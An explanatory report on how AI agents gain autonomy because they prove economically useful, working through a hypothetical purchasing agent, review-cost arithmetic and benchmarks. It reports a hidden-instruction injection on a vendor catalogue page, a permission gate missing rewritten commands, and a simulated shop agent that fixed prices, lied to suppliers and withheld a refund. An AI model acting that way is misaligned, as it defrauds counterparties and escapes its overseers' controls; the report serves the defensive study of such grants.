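# How AI agents gain autonomy by proving economically useful, and how such grants can be reviewed or limited

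## What does it mean for an AI agent to gain autonomy step by step?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, making payments or sending messages. Organisations often start agents on narrow tasks under close supervision, then loosen it step by step. The reason is usually economic, since the agent has proved useful and checking its work takes staff time. In this report, the usefulness argument is the claim that an agent should get wider authority because it has produced, or would produce, economic value.

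An invented but ordinary case shows how the steps add up. A manufacturer puts an agent in its purchasing department, and over a year or so the agent's job grows:

1. It drafts orders. An employee corrects them and sends them.
2. It places orders under $500 itself, after a manager approves each one.
3. It places orders under $500 without approval.
4. It negotiates with suppliers, and rents its own computing power when it needs more.

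Each of these steps looks small to the person who agrees to it. The manager who drops the approval requirement has probably watched months of small orders go through without trouble. But a system that began by filling in forms can now commit the company to deals with outsiders and increase its own resources.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

People use the words capability, authority, permission and autonomy loosely. Capability is what an agent can do if nothing stops it. Authority is what the surrounding system permits it to do on someone's behalf, such as charging a company account up to a limit. A permission is a single item of authority. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a human deciding or approving each step.

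Capability, authority and autonomy can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the developer (the company that builds the underlying model) releases a better version, and the manufacturer, as deployer, switches to it. The agent becomes more capable without anyone granting it anything, since the $500 limit still applies and the manager still approves every order. It is now better at finding discounts, and also better at writing a convincing case for an order nobody needs. If the manufacturer instead raises the limit to $5,000 and keeps the manager's approval, only the agent's authority grows. If it keeps the old model, the old limit and the old list of suppliers but removes the approval, only autonomy grows.

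Some products already separate autonomy from authority. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a "sandbox mode", which sets what the agent can technically access, and an "approval policy", which sets when it must stop and ask. If a user combines read-only access with a policy of never asking, Codex runs with no human involved but can't change any files, so it has high autonomy and very narrow authority. In the standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside its working folder, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI labels the setting that removes both the sandbox and the approvals "not recommended".

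*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same point with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. That agent may run unsupervised in the background all day, while an agent with many tools may keep stopping to consult its user. An agent's set of tools limits its "agency", which the paper defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency differs slightly from authority, since a company can forbid an agent to use a tool it has, but in practice taking away a tool limits both.

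### Five levels, named for what the user still does

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely to the car industry's levels of automated driving. It then adopts Feng and colleagues' scale, which names each level after the role left to the user.

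They illustrate the scale with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the purchasing agent.

| Level and user's role | The research request | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand | An employee builds the order; the agent looks up parts when asked |
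| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time | The agent drafts routine orders while an employee handles odd ones and corrects the drafts |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences; the user comments but may have no way to take over directly | The agent runs the month's purchasing and asks which suppliers the company prefers |
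| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action | The agent prepares each order; a manager approves it |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch | Orders go out; a manager can read the log |

An agent can operate at more than one level. The purchasing agent may be at level 5 for a $300 order and level 2 for a $30,000 one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents and found similar variation. ChatGPT Agent uses the same chat window for answering questions at level 1 and acting on websites at level 4, so users may not foresee which request will set off a real transaction. On business platforms, the level often changes between design and use. Users design an agent at level 1 or 2, choosing triggers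 and limits by hand, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, started by an incoming email or a change in a database. Users therefore grant the autonomy in a setting that feels fully under their control. The ratings are based on public documentation rather than tests of the agents' behavior, so they describe what the products offer.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a small, well-defined job. Nobody built their five versions of the research agent, but the sketches are enough to show that developers have this choice.

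*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, notes that one rival scale grades autonomy by task performance and another by the agent's role, and that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. But grading by performance counts every better model as more autonomous and leaves out the deployer's decision to stop checking its work.

The separation is less clean in measurement, though. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a pass mark, it counts as level 5. If not, a user gives it progressively more help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent built to ask for approval would score below level 5, but so would one that never asks and gets the work wrong. To learn how much autonomy the purchasing agent has, it's safer to look at its settings than at such a score.

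The framework also defines the "user" as whoever issued the request, which can be another AI. A purchasing agent that needs a production-planning agent's approval for every order would rank at level 4 even if no human were involved. Under the definition of autonomy given above, which counts only human decisions, the purchasing agent would be highly autonomous.

### The ways a permission can widen

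A deployer can loosen a permission without moving the agent up a level, because a permission has several dimensions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, set out a long list of ways in which delegated tasks differ. For the purchasing agent these matter most:

- Amount. The limit per order can rise from $500 to $5,000. It can also stay where it is while the number of orders grows: forty orders of $499 come to almost $20,000.
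- Duration. A permission can cover one order, one afternoon or every day until someone withdraws it.
- Range of actions. The agent may go from buying listed parts to negotiating terms. Vaguer instructions widen the range too, since "keep the plant supplied" leaves many more choices to the agent than "order 200 bolts".
- Reversibility. Drafting an email is easy to undo, and sending it to a supplier isn't. Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter controls on actions with irreversible effects, such as trades and database deletions.
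- Checking. A human can look before the agent acts, afterwards, or never.

A single approval can expand an agent's autonomy in more than one way. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user can respond to an approval request by allowing the action once or allowing that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option lasts longer and covers actions the user hasn't seen yet.

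A company that replaces prior approval with a monthly audit gives up more control when the agent's actions are hard to undo. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses contingent delegation, in which a subordinate starts a project without approval and the boss may evaluate it later and stop it at some cost. The boss then intervenes only when the loss is bigger than the cost of intervening. If cancelling an order costs the manufacturer $60, a sensible manager who notices a $40 mistake will let it stand. If the order can't be cancelled, her review may only improve later orders.

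Who reviews the agent's requests can also change. OpenAI lets Codex users send approval requests to a reviewing agent. The sandbox stays the same, so what the agent may do without approval hasn't grown, but a human no longer decides these requests.

An AI agent's autonomy may grow without distinct steps. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that uses statistical learning to adjust an AI's delegated authority continuously, whereas a conventional grant fixes it in advance. Under such a policy, the approval requirement could disappear without anyone at the manufacturer deciding to drop it. Whether the agent's authority should have an upper limit regardless of its record is a separate design question.

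### Formal and real authority

Permissions and approval settings describe who has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call this formal authority, and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and goes to whoever has the information. They give the example of a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board, and whose top executives may dominate the board but often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

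Their model makes this precise. A boss and a subordinate (both human, in 1997) must pick one project from several that look identical until someone investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. A boss who is informed picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. The uninformed boss accepts, because αB is better than nothing and choosing blind could be much worse. Her expected payoff is

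E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of investigating).

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. As a made-up example, suppose the purchasing manager looks properly into one order in ten, and the agent finds a workable supplier nine times in ten. She approves every order that goes out, but the agent effectively decides 81% of the orders and she decides 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough and nothing gets ordered.

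The boss's gain from investigating a little more is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, that is 0.60B when the agent succeeds half the time and 0.28B when it succeeds nine times in ten. So the more useful the agent becomes, the less even a perfectly rational boss gains from checking it. Control can shift away from her even if she is diligent and the agent's permissions stay the same. Data exist on whether real users behave this way. Aghion and Tirole also find that a boss learns less about each subordinate's proposals when she has many subordinates, and investigates only briefly when a decision will soon lose its value. An agent that sends a manager hundreds of requests a day, each holding up a delivery, creates both overload and urgency.

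Aghion and Tirole's model of human subordinates may apply only partly to software. In their model, the main benefit of giving away formal authority is initiative, since people put less effort into proposals when the boss may overrule them. There's no obvious reason to expect this of an AI purchasing agent, and without that benefit, the reason to remove the manager's approval is mostly to save the manager's time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an early attempt to apply the model to AI, considers systems strategic enough to act on beliefs about what the human knows, and suggests that this would affect their incentives to share information. For people, Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's does better by keeping the boss uninformed.

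The basic model's other weak point is its assumption that the boss can safely approve a project she knows nothing about, because the subordinate's favourite never loses her money. A purchasing agent, though, can propose an order from a fraudulent supplier. Aghion and Tirole note that when one of the options is harmful, an uninformed boss can still use her formal authority by refusing to sign until the subordinate has ruled that option out. This works only with what they call hard information, which the boss can verify at no cost. A signed quote from a known supplier comes closer to that standard than a fluent paragraph from the agent about why the supplier is best. A manager who accepts such paragraphs in place of quotes gives up the one use of her veto that doesn't require expertise.

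*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction to commercial AI systems. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. He bases this claim on theory, but his experiments test a related question, whether language models will reverse a recommendation when the business context changes. He found that the training vendors use to instil values made an openly available model much less able to do so. If that holds for purchasing, some of the control that the manager loses goes to the developer, because the developer's training helped determine which suppliers the agent favours and the manufacturer can't redo that training.

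*Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American law on people who act for others, for the point that a principal's control over how an agent uses its authority is seldom perfect. The manufacturer needs to know how imperfect its control has become, and it can't tell from its approval records. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the boss overrules proposals, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect her to reject. A manager who approves 99% of orders may have an agent that fits her preferences well, or she may have stopped reading the orders. The manufacturer could check by slipping in a few that she should refuse.

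## When does economic value justify a wider permission?

By slipping a few bad orders into the queue, the manufacturer can learn what share of errors its manager catches. It needs that figure to decide whether her approval is worth paying for. Applied to orders under $500, the usefulness argument for dropping her approval runs like this:

1. The agent makes few errors on these orders.
2. Reviewing every order costs more than the losses that review prevents.
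3. So the manufacturer should review fewer of them, or none.

The conclusion follows only if the agent keeps performing as it has and the second premise includes every loss that matters. Most of the serious objections concern these two assumptions.

### The case for dropping review

The best reason to cut review is that careful attention is scarce. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegating work to AI systems, gives the example of a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module, leaving less time for a fragile one. Suppose the purchasing manager spends a little over two minutes reviewing each order, which costs $2 in staff time. Reviewing fifty orders a day takes two hours that she could spend on a $30,000 contract.

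Keeping the approval step doesn't guarantee that the manager reads each order carefully, either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more work. Without the wider permission, the manager may end up approving fifty orders in a morning without reading them properly.

Withholding a permission can take up a reviewer's time, and it can also stop an agent from finishing valuable work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes an agent that needs a single query to a paid data service. A human buyer can sign a contract, open an account and approve invoices, but an agent in the middle of a task can't wait for those steps. If the approval requirement forces the agent to abandon the task, the value of that task is lost.

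Refusing a narrow permission may push people into granting a broad one. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, argue that people end up switching off any control that interrupts them at every consequential action. They work for Pheo, which makes a permission gate for agents, so they have an interest in the claim, and they don't measure how often this happens. But repeated requests do irritate some users. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes one who asked how to stop the computer requesting permission for things they had already told it to do.

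### Working the sum

Let p be the chance that an order contains an error, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L the loss when an error goes through, and c the cost of one review, including any delay. With review, the manufacturer pays c on every order and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average from errors that slip past. Without review it loses p × L. The difference between those two losses is p × d × L, so dropping review pays if

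p × d × L < c.

With c = $2, d = 0.8 and L = $200, the break-even error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 200), or 1.25%. Below that rate, review costs more than it saves.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes a fuller version of this comparison in its model of a worker who decides how hard to check an AI system's output. In the model, catching an error is valuable only if the worker can then do the task properly, and redoing it takes effort. L should therefore be the net saving from a caught error. If redoing a rejected order takes $15 of staff time, L falls to $185 and the break-even rate rises to about 1.35%.

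They find that the best policy can change abruptly, as it does here. The manufacturer should review every order at an error rate of 1.3% and none at 1.2%. If the agent gets slightly better, or the reviewer gets slightly worse at spotting errors, the best policy can switch from full review to no review.

The manager's incentives may also differ from her employer's. She spends the two minutes reading, but the company bears most of the loss from an error. If a $200 loss to the company matters only as much to her as losing $50 herself, her break-even error rate is 5%. With an agent that errs 3% of the time, she'd be rational to stop reading even though the company still needs her to read. Huang and colleagues show that this kind of mismatch can leave an institution worse off after it adopts AI, even if no one is biased or mistaken about how good the AI is.

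### How long a clean record has to be

The manufacturer doesn't know its true error rate, p, but it can estimate an upper limit from its record of past orders. If the orders are independent, the chance of n clean orders is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n orders with no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

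After 300 orders without an error, p is below about 1%, which is under the 1.25% break-even rate, so the grant passes. It would also have passed after 240.

| Case | c | d | L | Break-even p | Clean orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders under $500 | $2 | 0.8 | $200 | 1.25% | 240 |
| Same orders, with $2 of delay per review | $4 | 0.8 | $200 | 2.5% | 120 |
| Limit raised | $2 | 0.8 | $5,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
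| Manager who hardly reads | $2 | 0.1 | $200 | 10% | 30 |

If raising the limit means an error can cost $5,000, p must be below 0.05%, and showing that takes about 6,000 clean orders. A company that places two such orders each working day would need roughly twelve years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. A more thorough review would cost more than $2, which would loosen the requirement, but even at $20 per review the manufacturer would need 600 clean orders.

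Short records rule out very little. Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean approvals can't exclude a true failure rate as high as 25.9%, though they caution that this isn't a forecast. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is about 8.3%. On that assumption, the expected error rate after n clean orders is 1/(n + 2), so a manufacturer that only wants to be right on average could drop review after 79 clean orders. The 95% standard requires about three times as many because it guards against a lucky run.

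A single error greatly increases the number of trials needed. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that an evaluator needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one failure or 105 with two. For the purchasing agent, one error in 300 orders would put the upper limit on its error rate p at about 1.6%, which is too high for the grant. The agent would need about 380 orders with only that one error to qualify.

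It also matters who records the errors. If the manufacturer only knows about errors that the manager caught, its 300 clean orders put a limit on p × d rather than on p. Review could then be saving at most about 1% of $200, or just under $2, and the grant passes by about a cent. The record is worse still if the manufacturer counts only the orders that went out. Taneja and Weber warn that when a reviewer has been rejecting the bad cases, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer. They know of no way to recover the unsupervised failure rate from such a record alone.

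In the last row of the table, the manager catches only one error in ten, which makes dropping her review easier to justify because it prevents so little. At a 10% error rate, the manufacturer loses about $20 per order from errors with or without her. The inequality correctly implies that the manufacturer should stop paying $2 for her review, but that doesn't mean the agent should be placing orders. The manufacturer might do better to fix the review or go back to having an employee place them.

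*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, calculated the effect of lowering d, the assumed success rate of human review, from 90% to 80%. The average share of cases that had to go to a human rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. No policy that let the agent handle any cases itself could exceed 77.5% reliability. The paper did not observe reviewers at work, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) gives a reason to expect d to be low in practice. Under pressure or high volume, people who are nominally supervising a system can end up approving its output without checking it.

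### Losses the inequality misses

The inequality treats each order as a separate event, but an agent can make the same mistake on many orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case. A procurement agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review. At that markup, an agent placing forty $499 orders would overpay by about $3,300 in total.

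They add this to the cost calculation with a term for how errors spread. If a share a of orders goes unreviewed, the average cost per order is c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa), where h is the expected harm from an unreviewed order and β measures how much unreviewed errors compound. At β = 0 this gives the same all-or-nothing answer as before. The purchasing agent passed the simple inequality, but the result changes when errors compound. With its error rate at the 1% limit, h = 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60, and the book's illustrative β is 1.5. With no review, the average cost is $4 per order, twice the cost of reviewing everything. The cheapest policy is to review about 92% of orders, which saves less than two cents an order compared with reviewing them all.

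The 92% shows that a modest amount of repetition can reverse the answer. It isn't a recommendation because, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured β, or even the harm per unreviewed action, in a real deployment.

Repetition also makes the rule of three less reliable, because the rule assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots, whose trials may share equipment and operators. Similarly, 300 orders from the same four catalogues amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials of the purchasing agent.

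Rare large losses cause a different problem, because L is an average and the record may not include the losses that contribute most to it. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 99 cost $100 each and one costs $10,100. The average is still $200. But at a 1% error rate, the expensive error occurs on average once in 10,000 orders, so a 300-order record has only about a 3% chance of including it. The manufacturer would probably conclude that L is $100 and set its break-even rate twice as high as it should.

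A low error rate per order can also make a whole year of orders sound safer than it is. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5%, a thousand unattended actions will include five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Their gate sorts actions into 33 classes and keeps 13 of them under human control, however good the record. Those 13 include deploying software, deleting repositories and using credentials. They reason that a clean record can't make an irreversible action reversible. In the inequality, a longer record can lower the limit on p, but it doesn't change L.

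Some losses fall on people outside the company. Darapaneni and colleagues list those an order can affect who had no part in the decision to delegate: the vendor, its rival, and workers who depend on a safety-critical part. A $40 batch of substandard bolts is well under the $500 limit, but it could cause an injury that costs far more than the manufacturer pays. If L covers only the manufacturer's own losses, the grant can pass even if it leaves others worse off. The problem would be worse if many companies used the same model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that when many people take advice from similar systems, their decisions become correlated. A supplier that one agent misjudges may therefore lose most of its customers at once.

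The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that a record on small orders carries over to large ones. Three hundred clean orders for bolts don't test how an agent negotiates a $5,000 contract, where the terms are less standard and a fraudster has more to gain. The 6,000 clean orders in the table would have to be large orders. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cautions that statistical guarantees about agents' behavior depend on assumptions about whether results transfer to new conditions, and that audits don't test those assumptions.

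### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face oppose any grant of full autonomy to AI agents. They collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys and research. They sorted the benefits and harms under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, then asked how each changes over five levels of agent. The levels range from programs where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to agents where the model writes and runs new code.

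Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people rise as users cede control. They find that some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, rise too, but they see no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. Supporters of full autonomy reply that very advanced systems could help with problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that humans should keep some control even over those systems.

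The paper's evidence is qualitative and can't establish whether a particular grant is worthwhile. Giving an employee a company credit card also raises risk, and companies still do it. The paper's main conclusion doesn't rule out letting the purchasing agent place orders under $500 without approval, because that conclusion concerns fully autonomous agents, which the paper defines as able to write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. The purchasing agent only chooses among functions that people have given it.

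In this example, the danger depends more on what the agent can access than on whether it writes code, so that definition doesn't indicate the danger very well. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, which takes no new code, but a coding agent that writes and runs programs in a sealed folder may be unable to hurt anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues' position is much stronger if the concern is that the agent could get around its own limits. A $500 limit that holds caps the manufacturer's direct spending per order. If the agent can write code that bypasses the limit, L has no obvious maximum, the break-even error rate falls towards zero, and no achievable record is long enough to show that the agent meets it. Their historical example fits this concern. In 1980, computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were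 heading for North America, and people exposed the error by comparing different warning systems. Years of reliable operation would have been a poor reason to remove those people.

### Does bounded delegation capture most of the value?

Gong argues that the economic value of agents comes from widening the set of actions that people can safely delegate, rather than from maximising autonomy. In practice, that means giving an agent a wallet with a spending cap, a time limit and a list of approved counterparties, and requiring human approval above a threshold. *Much Ado About Autonomy*, a newsletter essay for a general audience, makes a similar case. It argues that businesses can get enormous value from agents that carry out objectives set by humans, without needing agents that originate new ones. Neither source measures how much value is lost by limiting agents in these ways.

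As a rough illustration, suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a month, of which 900 are small (L = $200) and 100 are large (L = $5,000). The error rate is 0.3% for both, with c = $2 and d = 0.8 as before.

- Dropping review of the small orders saves $1,800 and lets through an extra $432 of losses, for a net gain of $1,368.
- Dropping review of the large orders saves $200 and lets through an extra $1,200, for a net loss of $1,000.

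The bounded grant is worth $1,368 a month, compared with $368 for removing all review. This difference depends on large orders costing little to review relative to the money they put at risk. If reviewing a large order cost more than $12, perhaps because the delay held up production, dropping that review would also save money on average. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether it could accept an occasional $5,000 loss.

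Taneja and Weber tested how many interruptions a bounded grant could remove. They had an agent follow 53 "skills", which are packages of written instructions, while their gate checked each command. The gate interrupted the agent 170 times. Letting reads, documentation, tests and ordinary commands run unattended would have removed 145 of these, or 85%. The other 25 involved actions that the gate never releases. The agent attempted such actions while following 23 of the skills, and the gate stopped it every time. The test covered only one agent running one model, the company that makes the gate ran it, and interruptions are only a proxy for economic value. Still, the result supports the idea that most approval requests concern actions a company might reasonably let through.

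A bounded grant also needs limits that fit the risk. A cap per order wouldn't have stopped the forty overpriced orders, though a weekly spending cap would have reduced the damage. Neither cap would stop the $40 batch of bad bolts, so the manufacturer should require approval for safety-critical parts at any price. One OpenClaw user in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* set limits by type of action, letting the agent prepare outgoing messages but requiring human approval before any were sent.

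The limits must also hold when something goes wrong. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in equivalent forms, their gate detected an average of only 52% of them across eight rewriting techniques. They also concede that an agent with access to the same machine could edit the configuration that installs the gate. Gong recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so they still apply if the software directing the agent misbehaves. For the manufacturer, that means asking its bank to enforce the spending cap on an account whose settings the agent can't change.

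## How strong is the evidence that agents are useful, and who produces it?

A spending cap limits what the purchasing agent can lose, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the agent is worth using. Until it has its own record of the agent's work, it must rely on other people's evidence: tests on office tasks, trials in which an agent runs a small business, and results from firms that already use agents. Companies that sell AI produce much of this evidence. Most of it is about how well agents do the work, but the manufacturer also needs to know how they handle its money and treat its suppliers.

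### Tests priced in human work

OpenAI built one of the broadest tests of office work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the researchers priced each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage for that job. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

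The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the top score in February 2026 at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI has since built an internal follow-up, GDPval v2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat its predecessor on that test by 6.2 percentage points. Buyers can't work out from that gain alone how often the new model matches a professional.

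Patwardhan and colleagues also compare the cost of review with the savings from using a model. On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86. Let w be the model's win rate against the professional and M its fee. Someone who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result falls short can expect to spend

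M + $86 + (1 − w) × $361.

For GPT-5, w was 39% and M was under a dollar, so the expected cost was about $307, a saving of 15%. Because M is so small, a single try saves money only if w is above roughly 86/361, or 24%. GPT-4o's w was below that, so using it made the work more expensive. The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than a professional working alone.

| Model | Win rate | Nobody reviews | Try once, review, redo if needed | Keep trying until a result passes review |
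|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 looks 474 times cheaper than a professional if nobody checks its work, and 1.18 times cheaper if someone checks it once. A company that bought agents hoping for savings close to the larger figure has a strong incentive to stop reviewing their work. But the larger figure ignores quality, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure includes the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

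Other experts did grade the GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, and they called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 2% of everything it produced was catastrophic. If an $86 review would catch all of these failures, skipping it loses money once the average failure costs more than about $5,000.

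GDPval leaves out work that involves communicating with people, using proprietary software or handling personal data. The model gets full instructions, produces its files and stops. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A high score therefore suggests that the purchasing agent could prepare a sound comparison of three quotes. It doesn't measure how the agent would respond to a supplier who offers a discount for a larger order, or whether it would stay within its $500 limit.

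*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, such as animations, product designs and floor plans, that human professionals had already completed. Most of these professionals were freelancers on Upwork. The projects took them 29 hours on average and cost an average of $633, with a median of $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Center is a nonprofit that developed the index with Scale AI, a data company.

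In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference to the longer projects in the index and to the models' general weakness with images, video and sound. Both sellers and critics of agents could therefore have cited an accurate score to support their case. The manufacturer should give more weight to GDPval because purchasing is more like spreadsheet work than animation, but neither test requires an agent to place an order.

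Even a 15.8% success rate doesn't establish that agents are cheaper than freelancers. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 in model fees per project. If the agent always spent the full amount, a client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result. The real cost is lower, because the Center chose a cap that most projects wouldn't reach. But the client must also pay someone to check the results and find the roughly one in six that is acceptable.

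Giving this job to another AI is risky. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between them. But a company that used it to decide how much work to delegate would have overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

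Some newer tests better reflect the disorder of a real office. The testing company Artificial Analysis built one, AA-Briefcase, from thousands of chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 led the ranking but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by combining several sources. A reviewer with two minutes per order has little time to find such errors. As agents improve, she may catch a smaller share of their errors, which would make her review look less worth paying for.

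Scores on another recent test are higher. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them and scored 77.4% with partial credit. Partial credit may be reasonable for a draft that an employee will finish, but not for an order with the right part and the wrong quantity.

The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard. Epoch would have to use the work itself, so it has more reason than a seller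 to notice faults, but it is a single, unusual employer.

### Agents that run a small business

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, acted as its wholesaler, so it had less contact with outsiders than it appeared to have.

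The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discount codes to employees who asked for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for about $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted a customer. Employees could still talk the agent into bad decisions. It was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids this. It also offered to hire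 a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly all of its stock.

The shop's profits improved much faster than the agent's resistance to manipulation. A manager who saw only the second-phase accounts might have raised the agent's spending limit, although the onion contract was a good reason not to. The trial is limited as evidence about ordinary businesses because many of the customers were AI company employees who enjoyed trying to fool the agent. A supplier negotiating with the purchasing agent would be less likely to try this for fun, but would have more money at stake.

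An agent can also earn more by misusing its authority. Andon Labs runs a simulated version of the shop, Vending-Bench, in which the agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to increase it. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a record balance of about $8,000. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, the model fixed prices with rival agents, lied to suppliers about being an exclusive customer and promised a refund that it never sent. No real person lost money, and the instruction plainly encouraged this behaviour, but companies also give sales staff targets. Anyone using profit alone to decide which model should get a larger budget would have chosen this one.

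### Results in firms

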